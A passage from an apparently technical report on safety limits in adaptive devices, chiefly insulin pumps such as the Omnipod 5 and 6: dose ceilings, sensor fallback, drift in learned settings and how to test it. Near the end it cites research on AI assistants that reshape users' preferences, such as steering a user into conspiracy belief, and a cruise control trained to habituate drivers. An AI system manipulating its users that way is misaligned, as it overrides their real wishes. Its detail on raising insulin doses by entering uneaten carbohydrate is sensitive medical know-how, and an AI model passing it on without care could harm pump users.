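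Insulin delivered at that ceiling can still be unsafe. An hour at the maximum gives 3.1 units more than the person's basal need, which would eventually lower glucose by about 156 mg/dL at the correction factor from the example above. The ceiling limits delivery while the next few sensor readings correct a bad prediction.

When a user starts the first pod, the software has no history to learn from. According to the user guide that Insulet filed with a US regulator, the software uses the basal rates that the user programmed until it has 48 hours of history, then switches to the Adaptive Rate. Insulet also restricts the maximum dose until the first pod change. Forlenza and colleagues found that the rate generally settles after two or three pod changes, or six to nine days.

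Like the programmed rates, the Max Basal limit that the user or clinician sets during setup then has no effect on normal automated dosing. It limits manual delivery, though anyone who set it low as a precaution might reasonably think it was a hard limit on all delivery. The ceiling on automated delivery is a multiple of the Adaptive Rate, which the software learns, so if that rate rises by 20%, the ceiling does too.

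A simple model shows when the rate could keep climbing. Let r be the Adaptive Rate in units a day, B the day's boluses, and k the average multiple of r that the automation delivers. Total daily insulin is then kr + B, and the software takes half:

next r = ½ × (k × r + B)

With 25 units of boluses and k = 1, r stays at 25. If high glucose keeps k at 1.5, r climbs towards 50. At k = 2 or above, r keeps rising. At k = 2, for example, it goes from 25 to 37.5 at the next pod change and then to 50, and the ceiling of four times r rises with it. Insulet's algorithm is proprietary and surely more elaborate, but the model shows that the climb stops because more insulin lowers glucose, which lowers k. This protection depends on the sensor and fails if the sensor reads too high. According to FDA's summary, hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, can falsely raise the readings,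 so people who take it should not use the system.

A cap on the total dose would stop it from climbing whatever the sensor read, but the right cap for insulin is hard to choose. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of two Omnipod 5 users went from 46.8 units a day before pregnancy to 122.2 at delivery. A cap at twice the starting dose would have left this user short of insulin. The same problem arises more slowly in children who grow up with a pump. A limit on how much the rate may change in a week, or a cap that a clinician has to renew, would fit such cases better.

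### When the sensor goes silent

If the Omnipod 5 receives no glucose readings for 20 minutes, it enters a state called Automated: Limited. Under the first clearance, it may then deliver insulin no faster than the programmed basal rate, which no longer affects normal operation.

A program the user has forgotten to update is therefore a hazard. Suppose a user programmed 1.2 units an hour two years ago and has since lost weight, so the learned rate is now 0.7. If the pump fell back to 1.2, it would deliver 0.5 units too much every hour, with no sensor to show the effect. The rule in the first clearance allows this fallback but does not require it, because the rule sets only an upper limit.

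The Omnipod 6 algorithm, which FDA (2026) cleared on 29 June, closes the gap. Its fallback rate does not exceed the lower of the programmed rate and the rate based on past use. In this example, the user would get at most 0.7.

### What changed with the Omnipod 6

In December 2025, the FDA cleared an Omnipod 5 update that added a target glucose of 100 mg/dL and, according to Fierce Biotech, reduced interruptions to automated dosing during long periods of high glucose. The Omnipod 6 keeps the target range of 100 to 150 mg/dL and the five-minute cycle. Its Adaptive Rate learns from the user's bolus behaviour as well as the amount of insulin they have used, so the automation gives more insulin when the user tends to give less.

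This addresses a weakness that Insulet acknowledges in the Omnipod 5. People who skip meal boluses have a lower total daily insulin dose, so the software underestimates their basal needs and responds more weakly to the high glucose that follows a missed bolus.

Insulet tested the new algorithm in STRIVE, a trial in which 132 participants used the Omnipod 6 and the Omnipod 5 for four weeks each, in random order. Hospital Management reported that among people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 77% of the time on the Omnipod 6 and 73% on the Omnipod 5. Some of the gain may come from a lower glucose target, which Medical Device Developments reported was 100 mg/dL on the Omnipod 6 and 110 on the Omnipod 5.

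In the next phase of the trial, participants aimed for no more than three boluses a day for four to six weeks. They gave nearly 50% fewer boluses, and the automation delivered more insulin. Time below 70 mg/dL was no worse than on the Omnipod 5 by the trial's criterion, and nobody had a severe low in either phase.

The participants all went from regular boluses to fewer. Someone who starts announcing every meal after months of skipping boluses would, for a while, receive full meal doses on top of a basal rate that the software had raised to make up for the missed boluses. Accounting for insulin on board and the low-glucose cut-offs should prevent much of the excess. A trial could test whether they prevent enough by asking people to resume their boluses.

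### What other systems let the user change

Pumps differ quite a bit in how they divide the work between user and software. The table follows the ADCES chart, with corrections from regulators' and researchers' documents. The chart doesn't cover the Omnipod 6.

| System | Settings that change automated doses | What the software learns | Automatic correction boluses | If sensor data stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
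| Omnipod 5 | Target: 100 to 150 mg/dL in the US | Basal rate, at each pod change | None | Basal only, capped at the programmed rate |
| MiniMed 780G | Target: 100, 110 or 120; insulin duration | Basal rate, every midnight | Up to one every 5 minutes | A fixed learned rate, then programmed rates |
| Control-IQ | Basal rates; correction factor | Little: it adjusts the programmed rates | Up to one an hour | Programmed rates |
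| twiist | Basal rates; maximum basal rate; target range within 87 to 180 | Little: it adjusts the programmed rates | None | Programmed rates |
| iLet | Target: 110, 120 or 130 | Basal, meal and correction doses | Up to one every 5 minutes | Doses from fingerstick readings for up to 72 hours, then none |

Other sources support most of the chart. FDA's summary confirms Control-IQ's target range of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, and Chillakanti and colleagues give the same targets as the chart for the 780G and the iLet. They also list total daily insulin among Control-IQ's inputs, which the chart leaves out. The chart describes the Omnipod 5's fallback rate as set by the algorithm but omits FDA's ceiling at the programmed rate, which a safety reviewer most needs to know. The chart is the only source for the twiist row.

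The iLet from Beta Bionics goes furthest in taking settings away from the user. Setup requires only a body weight. Instead of counting carbohydrates, users announce whether each meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* also describes this scheme. Users can't give themselves a bolus at all. Having so few settings prevents them from entering a false insulin duration, but it leaves the software's internal limits as the only bound on the dose.

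The twiist pump adjusts programmed basal rates, up to a maximum that the user sets. ADCES gives a recommended maximum of five times the highest basal rate. These settings don't change on their own, but they can go out of date. They also give the pump a known state to return to. A pump that learns all its rates has no programmed rate to fall back on, so iLet users need another way to take insulin if their sensor is not working for more than three days.

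### The dose limits in Insulet's patent

Pump makers seldom publish every limit in their software. Insulet's *Safety constraints for a control algorithm based drug delivery system*, a patent that goes back to a 2018 application, lists many that a pump could use. A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what is in its product. This one describes a ceiling of six times basal per cycle, for example, while Insulet gives four times the Adaptive Rate for the Omnipod 5. The list is still useful to anyone designing or reviewing a pump.

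The amounts below are for a person with a basal rate of 1 unit an hour.

| Situation | Limit on automated insulin |
|---|---|
| Any single cycle | 6 times basal, or 0.5 units in five minutes |
| The pump has given 3 times basal over 3 hours (9 units) | Basal |
| Glucose is under a threshold, such as 10 mg/dL below target | Basal |
| Glucose is under 60 mg/dL | None |
| Glucose rises fast after a low | Basal, for 25 minutes for example |
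| The pump has given much less than basal (a shortfall of over 3 units) | Return to basal and alert the user |

The first two limits and the last depend only on insulin delivery, so they still work when the sensor is wrong. At 0.5 units per cycle, a pump responding to a falsely high reading would reach 9 units after 18 cycles, or an hour and a half, and then drop to the basal rate. The shortfall rule covers the opposite error, in which a falsely low reading keeps the pump off until ketones start to build up.

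The rule for fast rises is meant to prevent a second low after the user treats the first. People treat a low with fast-acting sugar, which raises glucose quickly. Software that has no record of the sugar treats the rise as the start of a large meal, and if it responds with insulin, it can cause another low. Besides holding the pump to basal, the patent suggests filtering the rate of change that the algorithm uses. Suppose glucose is back at 80 mg/dL and rising by 4 mg/dL a minute. A straight-line forecast gives 200 mg/dL in half an hour, which calls for insulin. If the filter halves the rate, the forecast is 140 mg/dL. In the patent's example, the filter applies for 30 minutes after glucose climbs back above 70 mg/dL.

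When glucose readings were missing, the pump described in the patent would rely on the last prediction for three cycles and then choose a response based on the last glucose value. If that value was 60 mg/dL or lower, the pump would stop immediately for an hour. At higher values, it might stop for 20 or 45 minutes or resume basal insulin, depending on what the algorithm had been recommending.

The patent allows the basal rate behind these limits to come from the user's program, from body weight or from the software's own record of daily insulin. A limit of three times a learned rate drifts with that rate, while a limit based on weight does not. A reviewer should ask what each limit is in units per hour for a particular patient, and whether that figure could be different next month.

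*Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Zanfardino, Iafusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a different limit for the TouchCare Nano, a pump from the Chinese company Medtrum. The pump leaves automated mode after giving about twice the daily basal dose within eight hours. For someone who needs 24 units of basal insulin a day, that is 48 units, or six times the normal rate. None of the 76 children and teenagers in the study had a severe low in six months. The study also gives a lower limit of about a quarter of the daily basal dose in five hours. For the same person that would be 6 units, more than the 5 they normally need in five hours, so the published figure is probably a mistake.

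### Carbohydrates that nobody eats

Users who find a pump too cautious can get a larger dose by entering carbohydrate they don't eat. In many pumps this also avoids the subtraction of insulin on board, which the calculator applies to corrections but not to the part of the dose that covers food. In the worked example, the pump offered 0.3 units. At one unit per 10 g, entering 15 g of carbohydrate adds 1.5 units and raises the dose to 1.8 units. The false two-hour setting led to the same dose and the same fall towards 35 mg/dL.

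The best numbers come from a Turkish study by Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues (2024), *Does minimed 780G insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* It compared the carbohydrate that 29 children and young adults entered into their pumps with the amount they recorded in weighed food diaries. After three months, they entered 221 g a day and recorded eating 185 g. After six months, they entered 230 g a day, 25% more than the 184 g they recorded. The researchers suspect that users were entering carbohydrates to bring down high glucose after forgetting a meal bolus, but they call this speculation.

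Another possible explanation is that people may leave snacks out of a food diary or honestly miscount, which is common. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites a study in which people overestimated 49% of small meals and underestimated 64% of large ones. But miscounting should have affected the participants before automation too, and according to the study, announced and recorded amounts agreed then. The printed baseline figures, 119 g announced and 187 g recorded, don't agree, so at least one looks like an error.

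Sometimes clinicians suggest overstating. In *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, Chillakanti and colleagues report that participants in CRISTAL, a trial of the 780G in pregnancy, were advised to do this. The trial missed its main goal for time in range over the whole day, but participants had better glucose control overnight and fewer lows.

The ADCES chart suggests that people make false entries when a pump gives them no direct way to request more insulin. It warns against false entries for only two of its five systems, the 780G and the iLet, which are also the only two that do not let users override a dose. For the other three, it advises against overriding the calculator's suggestion. An Omnipod 5 user who wants more insulin can change the suggested dose, as the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics confirms.

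### Are the limits too tight?

One view is that this shows the limits are too tight. When trial researchers tell participants to give a pump false information, the pump is failing to meet a need that competent people recognise. Manufacturers have since loosened their limits. The Omnipod's lowest glucose target dropped from 110 to 100 mg/dL, and the Omnipod 6 gives more automated insulin than its predecessor when users bolus less. STRIVE, its trial, recorded no severe lows.

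CamAPS FX, a British system, has a button called Boost, which raises the software's estimate of the user's insulin needs by about 35%. The software still responds to glucose and keeps the same target. *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″* (Royston, Bergford and colleagues, 2024) analysed a year of data from 7,464 users. They typically used Boost about four times a week, for about an hour each time, when their glucose averaged 229 mg/dL. The median user spent 0.0% of Boost time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.1% of the time when using neither Boost nor its opposite, Ease-off.

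That comparison is biased in Boost's favor. Someone who starts Boost at 229 is unlikely to be low within the hour, and because insulin acts for several hours, a low caused by Boost could occur after Boost had ended and be counted under ordinary use. The search for severe events was better designed because it also covered Boost use before each event. The one severe low found during Boost was in a user who had turned it on shortly after taking too large a manual correction.

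That case supports the opposite view, that workarounds show why limits are necessary. People tend to ask for more insulin when their glucose is high and the last dose seems not to be working, but often most of that dose has yet to act. Users who are free to change the limits also still enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten. The woman quoted in *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* could alter any setting on her open-source system. She tried that first, and added false carbohydrates when it didn't work.

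Automation also removes only part of an excessive meal dose. In *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, overstating a 45 g meal raised the typical bolus from 4.8 to 8.4 units. Basal insulin fell from 5.7 to 4.3 units, a drop that could be due to chance, so the system offset perhaps 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units. In simulations, overstated meals didn't increase time with low glucose, but unlike the pumps in the table above, this system could also give glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

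The two views mostly concern different limits. The evidence that pumps were too cautious is about the lowest target and the strength of automated dosing, particularly for people whose needs change with pregnancy or the menstrual cycle. None of it suggests that pumps subtract too much insulin on board, and entering carbohydrates that were not eaten bypasses that protection along with the others. Makers can allow lower targets and stronger automated dosing where trials support them, without changing how pumps subtract insulin on board.

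A button like Boost is a better way to get extra insulin than logging a meal that wasn't eaten. It can switch itself off and give less as glucose falls, and it leaves an accurate record. The software can use that record to exclude an hour of Boost from the data that sets next week's basal rate, but it cannot exclude a false meal, which looks the same in the log as a real one.

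## Limiting and detecting drift in learned settings

A learned setting can drift even when all the data behind it are accurate. Most limits on speed, torque and dose apply to one command at a time, so a device can stay within every limit and still operate permanently at the edge of its envelope, where it has the least room for error.

In the RSS example with a response time of 0.5 s, the minimum distance at 30 m/s was 39 m. A driver who keeps a 2.0 s gap follows at 60 m, so the car could take almost twice as long to start braking and still stop in time. If the learned gap shrinks to 1.3 s, the car follows at the minimum distance, and a 2 m error in the measured distance is enough to put it too close. A car that spends all its following time at the minimum, instead of 1% of it, is also a hundred times more likely to be there when the car ahead makes a rare emergency stop.

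### Two trials of weekly changes

The best evidence on small, regular changes comes from insulin dosing. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues, 2022) tested a pump system that changed two of the user's settings, the basal rate and the carbohydrate ratio. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, so a higher ratio means a smaller dose for the same meal. The trial, also known as International Diabetes Closed-Loop Trial 4, had 35 participants.

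These adults used the adaptive system for 13 weeks and their usual pump with a glucose sensor for another 13, in random order. The software changed the basal rate weekly for two weeks, then the ratio for up to five weeks, then the basal rate for two more. In the remaining weeks it changed the ratio or the controller's internal parameters. Step caps limited each weekly change to 0.2 units an hour for the basal rate and 15% for the ratio. Nobody supervised the changes. Participants could alter individual meal doses, but they could override the adaptation only by resetting it to the starting settings.

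Glucose was in range 69% of the time with the adaptive system and 66% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Time below 70 mg/dL was lower with the system (median 1.6% versus 3.0%). Basal rates barely changed overall, but the median carbohydrate ratio rose by 45%. For someone who started at 10 g per unit, that increase cuts the dose for a 60 g meal from 6.0 to 4.1 units.

The researchers partly blame software that gave too much weight to avoiding low glucose. Time in range was 75% during the first adaptation and 66% during the last, while time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed. No group used the same automation with fixed settings, so the trial can't show how much of that decline the weekly changes caused. It does show that a learned setting can drift far for reasons unrelated to the user's preferences. The cap on each step didn't prevent this, since three increases of 15% compound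 to 52%. The trial's schedule allowed eight increases, enough to triple the ratio.

Members of the same group had tested a more closely supervised version. HealthDay (2017) describes an uncontrolled trial with 30 adults in which the ratio changed only every four weeks, and clinicians and patients reviewed the changes.

A trial at McGill University kept some of that human review. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) studied 84 people who inject insulin instead of using a pump. For 12 weeks, half of them received weekly changes to their settings from an algorithm. The others used the same app without the algorithm, and they and their doctors changed the settings 65 times.

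HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the algorithm and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. But the glucose sensors showed no difference between the groups in time spent in the target glucose range.

Each week the app showed the old and new settings together, and it applied the new ones only after the participant acknowledged them. Participants overrode 41 of the 504 recommendations. If a setting had moved by more than 30% in total, a clinician also had to approve it. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes and approved all of them without modification, which could mean that the algorithm was right every time or that the review wasn't very thorough.

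The 30% rule is also weaker than a total cap. The software measured the change from the starting value or from the last value a clinician had approved, so each approval moved the reference point. Three approved increases of 30% each could raise a dose to 2.2 times its starting value.

### How small steps add up

The figures below are an illustration, not trial data. They apply the 15% step cap in the more dangerous direction, towards larger doses.

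| Weekly cuts of 15% | Carbohydrate ratio | Dose for a 60 g meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 g per unit | 6.0 units |
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 13.5 |

Every step stays within the cap, but the dose more than doubles in five weeks. If the original ratio was right, the extra 7.5 units would be enough to lower glucose by 375 mg/dL at the correction factor used earlier, which is far more than a person could survive without taking sugar.

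The cap also allows larger increases in dose than decreases. Cutting the ratio by 15% raises the dose by 18%, while raising the ratio by 15% lowers the dose by only 13%. A designer who wants to limit the dose should cap the dose itself. An absolute cap affects people unequally, because 0.2 units an hour can be a tenth of one person's basal rate and half of another's.

In a 13-week trial, drift in the learned settings can accumulate for only 13 weeks. People use a commercial pump for years, so it needs an explicit limit on total drift.

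### Total caps and leakage

The simplest limit on drift is a cap on total change, which a clinician can renew if the user's needs really have changed. The renewal screen should show the original value as well as the latest approved one, because otherwise the reviewer sees only another 30% change and not how far the setting has moved in total.

Drift is an old problem in adaptive control, where controllers adjust their own parameters. *Robust adaptive droop control for DC microgrids* (2017) explains that even limited disturbances and model errors can make the parameters drift without end.

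One remedy is leakage, a constant pull towards the starting value:

next value = current value + learned change + λ × (starting value − current value)

Suppose a driver's corrections shorten a time gap by 0.02 s a day from 1.80 s, and λ is 0.1. The pull back toward 1.80 s grows as the gap shrinks, until it cancels the corrections at 1.60 s. With λ = 0.05, this happens at 1.40 s. In general, the setting can't move further from its start than the largest single learned change divided by λ. Limiting the total drift therefore takes both a step cap and leakage. The retention factor in assist-as-needed control works the same way, except that it pulls toward zero.

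*Dynamic Adaptation Gains for Nonlinear Systems with Unmatched Uncertainties* (2023) uses leakage to return a controller's learning rates to normal after a disturbance passes. But leakage also counteracts correct learning. As *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) points out, a controller with leakage can't be relied on to find the true value of what it estimates. For example, if a driver wants a gap of 1.5 s, and each day the software moves the gap 10% of the way to that preference while leakage moves it 5% of the way back to 1.80 s, the gap settles at 1.60 s and the driver has to keep correcting it.

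Leakage is suitable only when the starting value stays safe. A longer following gap is nearly always safe, but an old basal rate can be dangerous for an insulin pump user who has since lost weight, and leakage would keep pulling the dose back towards it.

### Projection onto an allowed set

Another remedy, projection, replaces a forbidden proposal with a nearby permitted one. For a single setting, this can be as simple as a cap. Projection is more useful when the harm comes from a combination of settings.

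Suppose an exoskeleton starts with 15 cm steps that last 1.0 s each, a speed of 0.15 m/s, and the total change in each setting is capped at 20%. The software can lengthen the step to 18 cm and shorten its duration to 0.8 s without exceeding either cap, but this raises the speed by 50%, to 0.225 m/s. If the allowed set also limits speed to 0.18 m/s, projection moves the proposal to the nearest point that satisfies all the limits. When distance is measured with both settings as percentages of their starting values, that point is a 16.5 cm step lasting 0.92 s.

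Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, analyse a smoother version with an inner and an outer boundary. Inside the inner boundary, the software learns freely. Between the two, the method removes a share of each outward change, and this share grows to 100% at the outer boundary. It leaves inward changes intact. For example, suppose the inner boundary is 0.3 s from the starting gap and the outer one is 0.4 s from it. At 0.35 s, an outward change of 0.020 s shrinks to about 0.011 s.

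The proof that the setting never leaves the outer boundary assumes continuous adjustment. A device that updates once a day can cross the boundary in a single step. If the setting is already 0.38 s from its starting value, a proposed further change of 0.2 s would shrink to 0.045 s and still put the setting outside. The device therefore also needs a cap on step size, or a final check that trims any excess beyond the boundary.

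The boundary should come from an analysis of what speed, force or dose causes harm, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) found that projection prevented drift in experiments, but reports no known well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. It suggests running the controller without projection to see how far the parameters move. For a device that adapts to its user, this would make the observed drift the permitted range.

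Designers can also reduce drift with a dead zone, which stops learning while errors are small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) combines a dead zone with a minimum and maximum for each parameter. In the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), learning stops whenever the error is no larger than known disturbances could cause. A car could similarly ignore corrections of less than 0.1 s. This keeps random errors from accumulating, but it doesn't prevent drift when a driver consistently pushes for more.

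### A cumulative-sum alarm

Caps stop drift at a chosen point. An alarm can tell somebody about it earlier, and can also watch quantities that have no cap, such as the distance a car actually keeps in traffic. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, a study led by FDA researchers, use a cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control. For a time gap that might become too short, the rule is

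today's sum = yesterday's sum + (baseline − today's gap) − allowance

or zero if the result is negative. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose the baseline is 1.80 s, the gap falls by 0.02 s a day, the allowance is 0.05 s and the threshold is 0.5.

| Day | Gap | Shortfall from 1.80 s | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
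| 2 | 1.76 s | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.72 s | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1.68 s | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.64 s | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 1.62 s | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.60 s | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

The alarm comes on day 10, when the gap is 1.60 s.

If the average of the previous three days replaces the fixed baseline, the baseline falls along with the gap, and the shortfall is never more than 0.04 s. That is less than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm would still be silent on day 50, when the gap reached 0.80 s. A seven-day average would trigger the alarm, but only on day 21, when the gap was 1.38 s. If the gap fell by 0.01 s a day, the seven-day average wouldn't trigger the alarm either, while the fixed baseline would trigger it on day 15.

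Software that monitors data streams often compares new data with a reference that moves over time. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, notes that most approaches use sliding windows, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) implements both a moving reference, drawn from the recent past, and a fixed one, drawn from before the drift. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which focuses on gradual drift, measures its detectors against a baseline from before the drift. For preference-driven drift, the baseline should be the value that somebody approved.

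When the alarm monitors the learned setting itself, which has no random variation, a simple rule would work equally well. A warning set at 0.2 s below the starting value would also have come on day 10. The cumulative sum is more useful for noisy measurements. If the measured gap varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1 s, the example's allowance is half a standard deviation and its threshold is five standard deviations. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a two-sided alarm with these values detects a lasting shift of 0.1 s after about 10 readings and gives a false alarm about every 465 readings. A conventional chart, which reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, takes 44 readings to detect the same shift. The conventional chart detects large jumps slightly faster, so the chapter suggests running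 both.

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. Prathapan and colleagues simulated a sudden drop in a program's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one threshold, detection took 27 days on average, and there was a false alarm every 404 days. With a higher threshold, detection took 37 days, and there was a false alarm every 1,251 days. Across 100,000 cars checked daily, those rates would mean about 250 and 80 false alarms a day, respectively. An FDA tool described in an abstract from the optics society SPIE sets the allowance and threshold based on the false-alarm rate its user will accept. The method has an international standard, ISO's *Control charts*.

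Prathapan and colleagues also point out that the method needs an initial period of normal operation to establish the baseline, which is a problem when people are still learning to use the device. A wearer's first week with an exoskeleton may not reflect normal use, but a baseline taken after three months would include the drift from those months.

### Other signs worth logging

How often the safety filter changes commands is useful evidence of drift. If it changed one command in a thousand in January and one in fifty in June, the car is operating closer to its limits, even if it never crossed them. The log should also record traffic and weather, since heavy traffic or bad weather could make the filter intervene more often too.

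Overrides are harder to interpret. An increase may mean that the software is learning the wrong thing, while a decrease may mean that it has learned well or that the user has stopped paying attention. Frequent use of a temporary control such as Boost is clearer, because someone who needs it every evening probably has a setting that is wrong in the evening. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial in which participants were told not to use Boost routinely.

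Some drift is visible only across many users. When nearly everyone's settings drift the same way, the learning rule is a likelier cause than personal preference. In the trial by Pinsker and colleagues, the middle half of participants had ratio increases between 32% and 59%. In the McGill trial, by contrast, 12 people ended with higher basal and meal doses, 11 with lower ones, and the rest with a mixture, as one would expect if the algorithm was responding to individuals.

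Makers should also count how many users are at each limit. If many users cluster at one, the limit may be too tight, as the popularity of the lowest Omnipod 5 target perhaps suggested, or the software may be pushing everyone's settings outwards until they reach the limit. Users at the limit have the smallest safety margins in both cases, so the maker should check their incident records first. Makers may also be required to report some of these patterns to the authorities.

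### Responding to an alarm

| Response | Effect on the setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the user | None; learning continues | Users stop reading routine messages |
| Ask for confirmation | Waits for an answer | People approve by habit |
| Freeze learning | Stays at its present value | Keeps the drift that has already happened |
| Restore earlier settings | Returns to a stored value | Discards wanted changes, perhaps abruptly |

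Notification is enough for a small change that the user can feel and reverse. Confirmation is better when a change matters more, but the prompt has to state what changed. A driver can judge "Your following distance is now 18 m shorter than when you bought the car" but not "Update your preferences?" Weekly prompts should show the total change since the start as well as the change since last week.

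Freezing a learned setting allows time for an investigation. An insulin pump, for example, can hold its learned basal rate constant while the automation continues to respond to glucose. The freeze can't be permanent because the user's needs will keep changing.

Restoring earlier settings is the only response that undoes drift, and its risks depend on the device. A car can usually return to a longer following distance at once. An exoskeleton that suddenly withdrew support could make its wearer stumble, so it should return to its earlier settings in steps. With insulin, the old dose may itself be dangerous. Kobayati and colleagues decided against a trial in which participants would switch groups halfway, partly because they considered it unethical to reverse large dose changes. A clinician should check that the old settings still fit before a pump restores them.

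The device should keep several dated versions of its learned settings so that it can undo drift without a full reset. In the trial by Pinsker and colleagues, going back meant returning to the initial settings. The device must also set aside the data that caused the drift. If a car restores a 1.8 s gap but keeps the corrections that led to 1.2 s, it may learn 1.2 s again.

### When somebody else uses the device

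All these measures assume one user. Suppose two people share a car, and one likes a gap of 2.2 s and the other 1.2 s. With a single profile, the software could settle near 1.7 s, which suits neither, and each driver would undo the other's corrections on their next trip. The cautious driver could also get into a car that has just learned to follow closely.

Separate profiles keep drivers' preferences apart only if the car recognises the driver, and someone may be carrying another driver's phone or key. When the car is unsure, it should use the approved starting values and learn nothing. It should not use the last driver's profile, which would be more convenient but could apply one person's preferences to someone who never expressed them. The car should also return to its starting values when it is sold.

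The risk is greater in a clinic that uses one exoskeleton for many patients, because one patient's joint range and torque limits could injure the next. A therapist should therefore confirm the patient's identity and limits before the motors start. An alarm for sudden jumps can help catch mistakes, because a change of user tends to cause one, while drift is gradual.

### Should a preference count if the device produced it?

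A driver whose following gap has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.2 s may say that 1.2 s now feels right. They may mean it, but they might never have wanted a gap that short if the car hadn't shortened it in small steps.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies software that can change what its users want. In its example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. Software that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, and he will be satisfied with the result. Judging everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if he starts as a believer, the same rule keeps him one. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count. All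 of them either encourage unwanted influence or are so cautious that, in many situations, the software may do nothing.

The system that Zhao and colleagues built only fits corrections the driver has already made, so it isn't optimised to change the driver's preferences. But a maker might train a cruise control to minimise overrides over a year. Drivers override a setting less once they are used to it, so this training would reward the software for getting them used to whichever setting was easiest to deliver.

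Defenders of user autonomy would reply that the user's current wishes are the ones that matter. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant holds her to the first request, it overrules her current wishes. Experience also shapes most preferences, and often improves them. The experienced exoskeleton wearers who chose a stronger push than beginners also knew better what it felt like. Always favouring the original preference would mean following the choice users made when they knew least.

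This reply is convincing when users know that the setting has changed and bear the consequences themselves. A driver who never noticed the change hasn't really chosen it, and the people in the car ahead had no say in it. Showing drivers the change and letting them try the old setting for a week would make their choice more meaningful, although someone used to a 1.2 s following gap may still prefer it.

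A manufacturer could test how much of a user's preference comes from the device by slowly adjusting the setting from both directions in a simulator. Suppose a driver accepts a following gap of 1.9 s when it shrinks slowly from 2.4 s, and 1.3 s when it grows slowly from 1.0 s. That driver is comfortable across a range of gaps, and the one they settle on depends mostly on where the software started, so the software has no good reason to choose 1.3 s over 1.9 s.

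## Testing a device whose final settings are unknown

After months of adapting to its user, a device will no longer have the settings it was tested with. For example, a driver who would accept any following gap from 1.3 to 1.9 s may end up at either end of that range, depending on how the car's software learns. If the maker tests the car only at its factory gap of 2.0 s, it hasn't tested any gap in that range. Road tests, such as the Dutch ones of Tesla's system, have the same limit because they cover only the software and settings in use at the time.

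The maker can test the edges of the envelope by fixing each setting at its hard limits and checking that the device is still safe. If it is, how the software might reach those values matters much less. This approach works only if the fixed layer enforces the limits, the most dangerous value lies at an edge, and the test lasts long enough for harm to appear. Edge tests also can't show whether the software will choose a suitable value for a particular person, since a dose inside the envelope can still be twice what that person needs.

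A maker can also test the learning process itself, by exposing the device to users who behave in known ways and recording how its settings change. This can reveal drift, or a setting that always ends up at its limit. It can't cover behaviour the testers didn't think of, and it doesn't establish that the final settings are safe. It works best combined with testing the settings themselves. The maker can run the learning process first, load the most extreme settings it produces into a fresh device, and test that device as if it were a new product.

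### How Insulet tested the Omnipod 5

The 36 people in the pre-pivotal study spent about 72 hours at each of three assigned targets (130, 140 and 150 mg/dL), then chose their own targets for five days. The pump's learned basal rate takes six to nine days to settle, so participants changed targets before it had settled. Each participant's first target was also tested mostly during the first pod, when the software restricts the dose.

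All three assigned targets were at the cautious end of the range. The lowest target, 110 mg/dL, is where low glucose is most likely, and only people who chose it tested it, for about 89 person-days in total. Starting with the safer targets is reasonable in a first home study, but it leaves the more important end of the range for later.

The participants also had help that ordinary users don't. Forlenza and colleagues describe a monitoring system that texted the investigators when a participant's glucose fell below 55 mg/dL or stayed below 70 for 20 minutes, and the investigators then contacted the participant. Sixteen people spent the first two days in a supervised hotel or rental house. The absence of severe lows therefore can't be credited to the pump alone. Earlier studies of the algorithm were tougher in one respect, because they included missed meal boluses, oversized boluses, high-fat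 meals and exercise.

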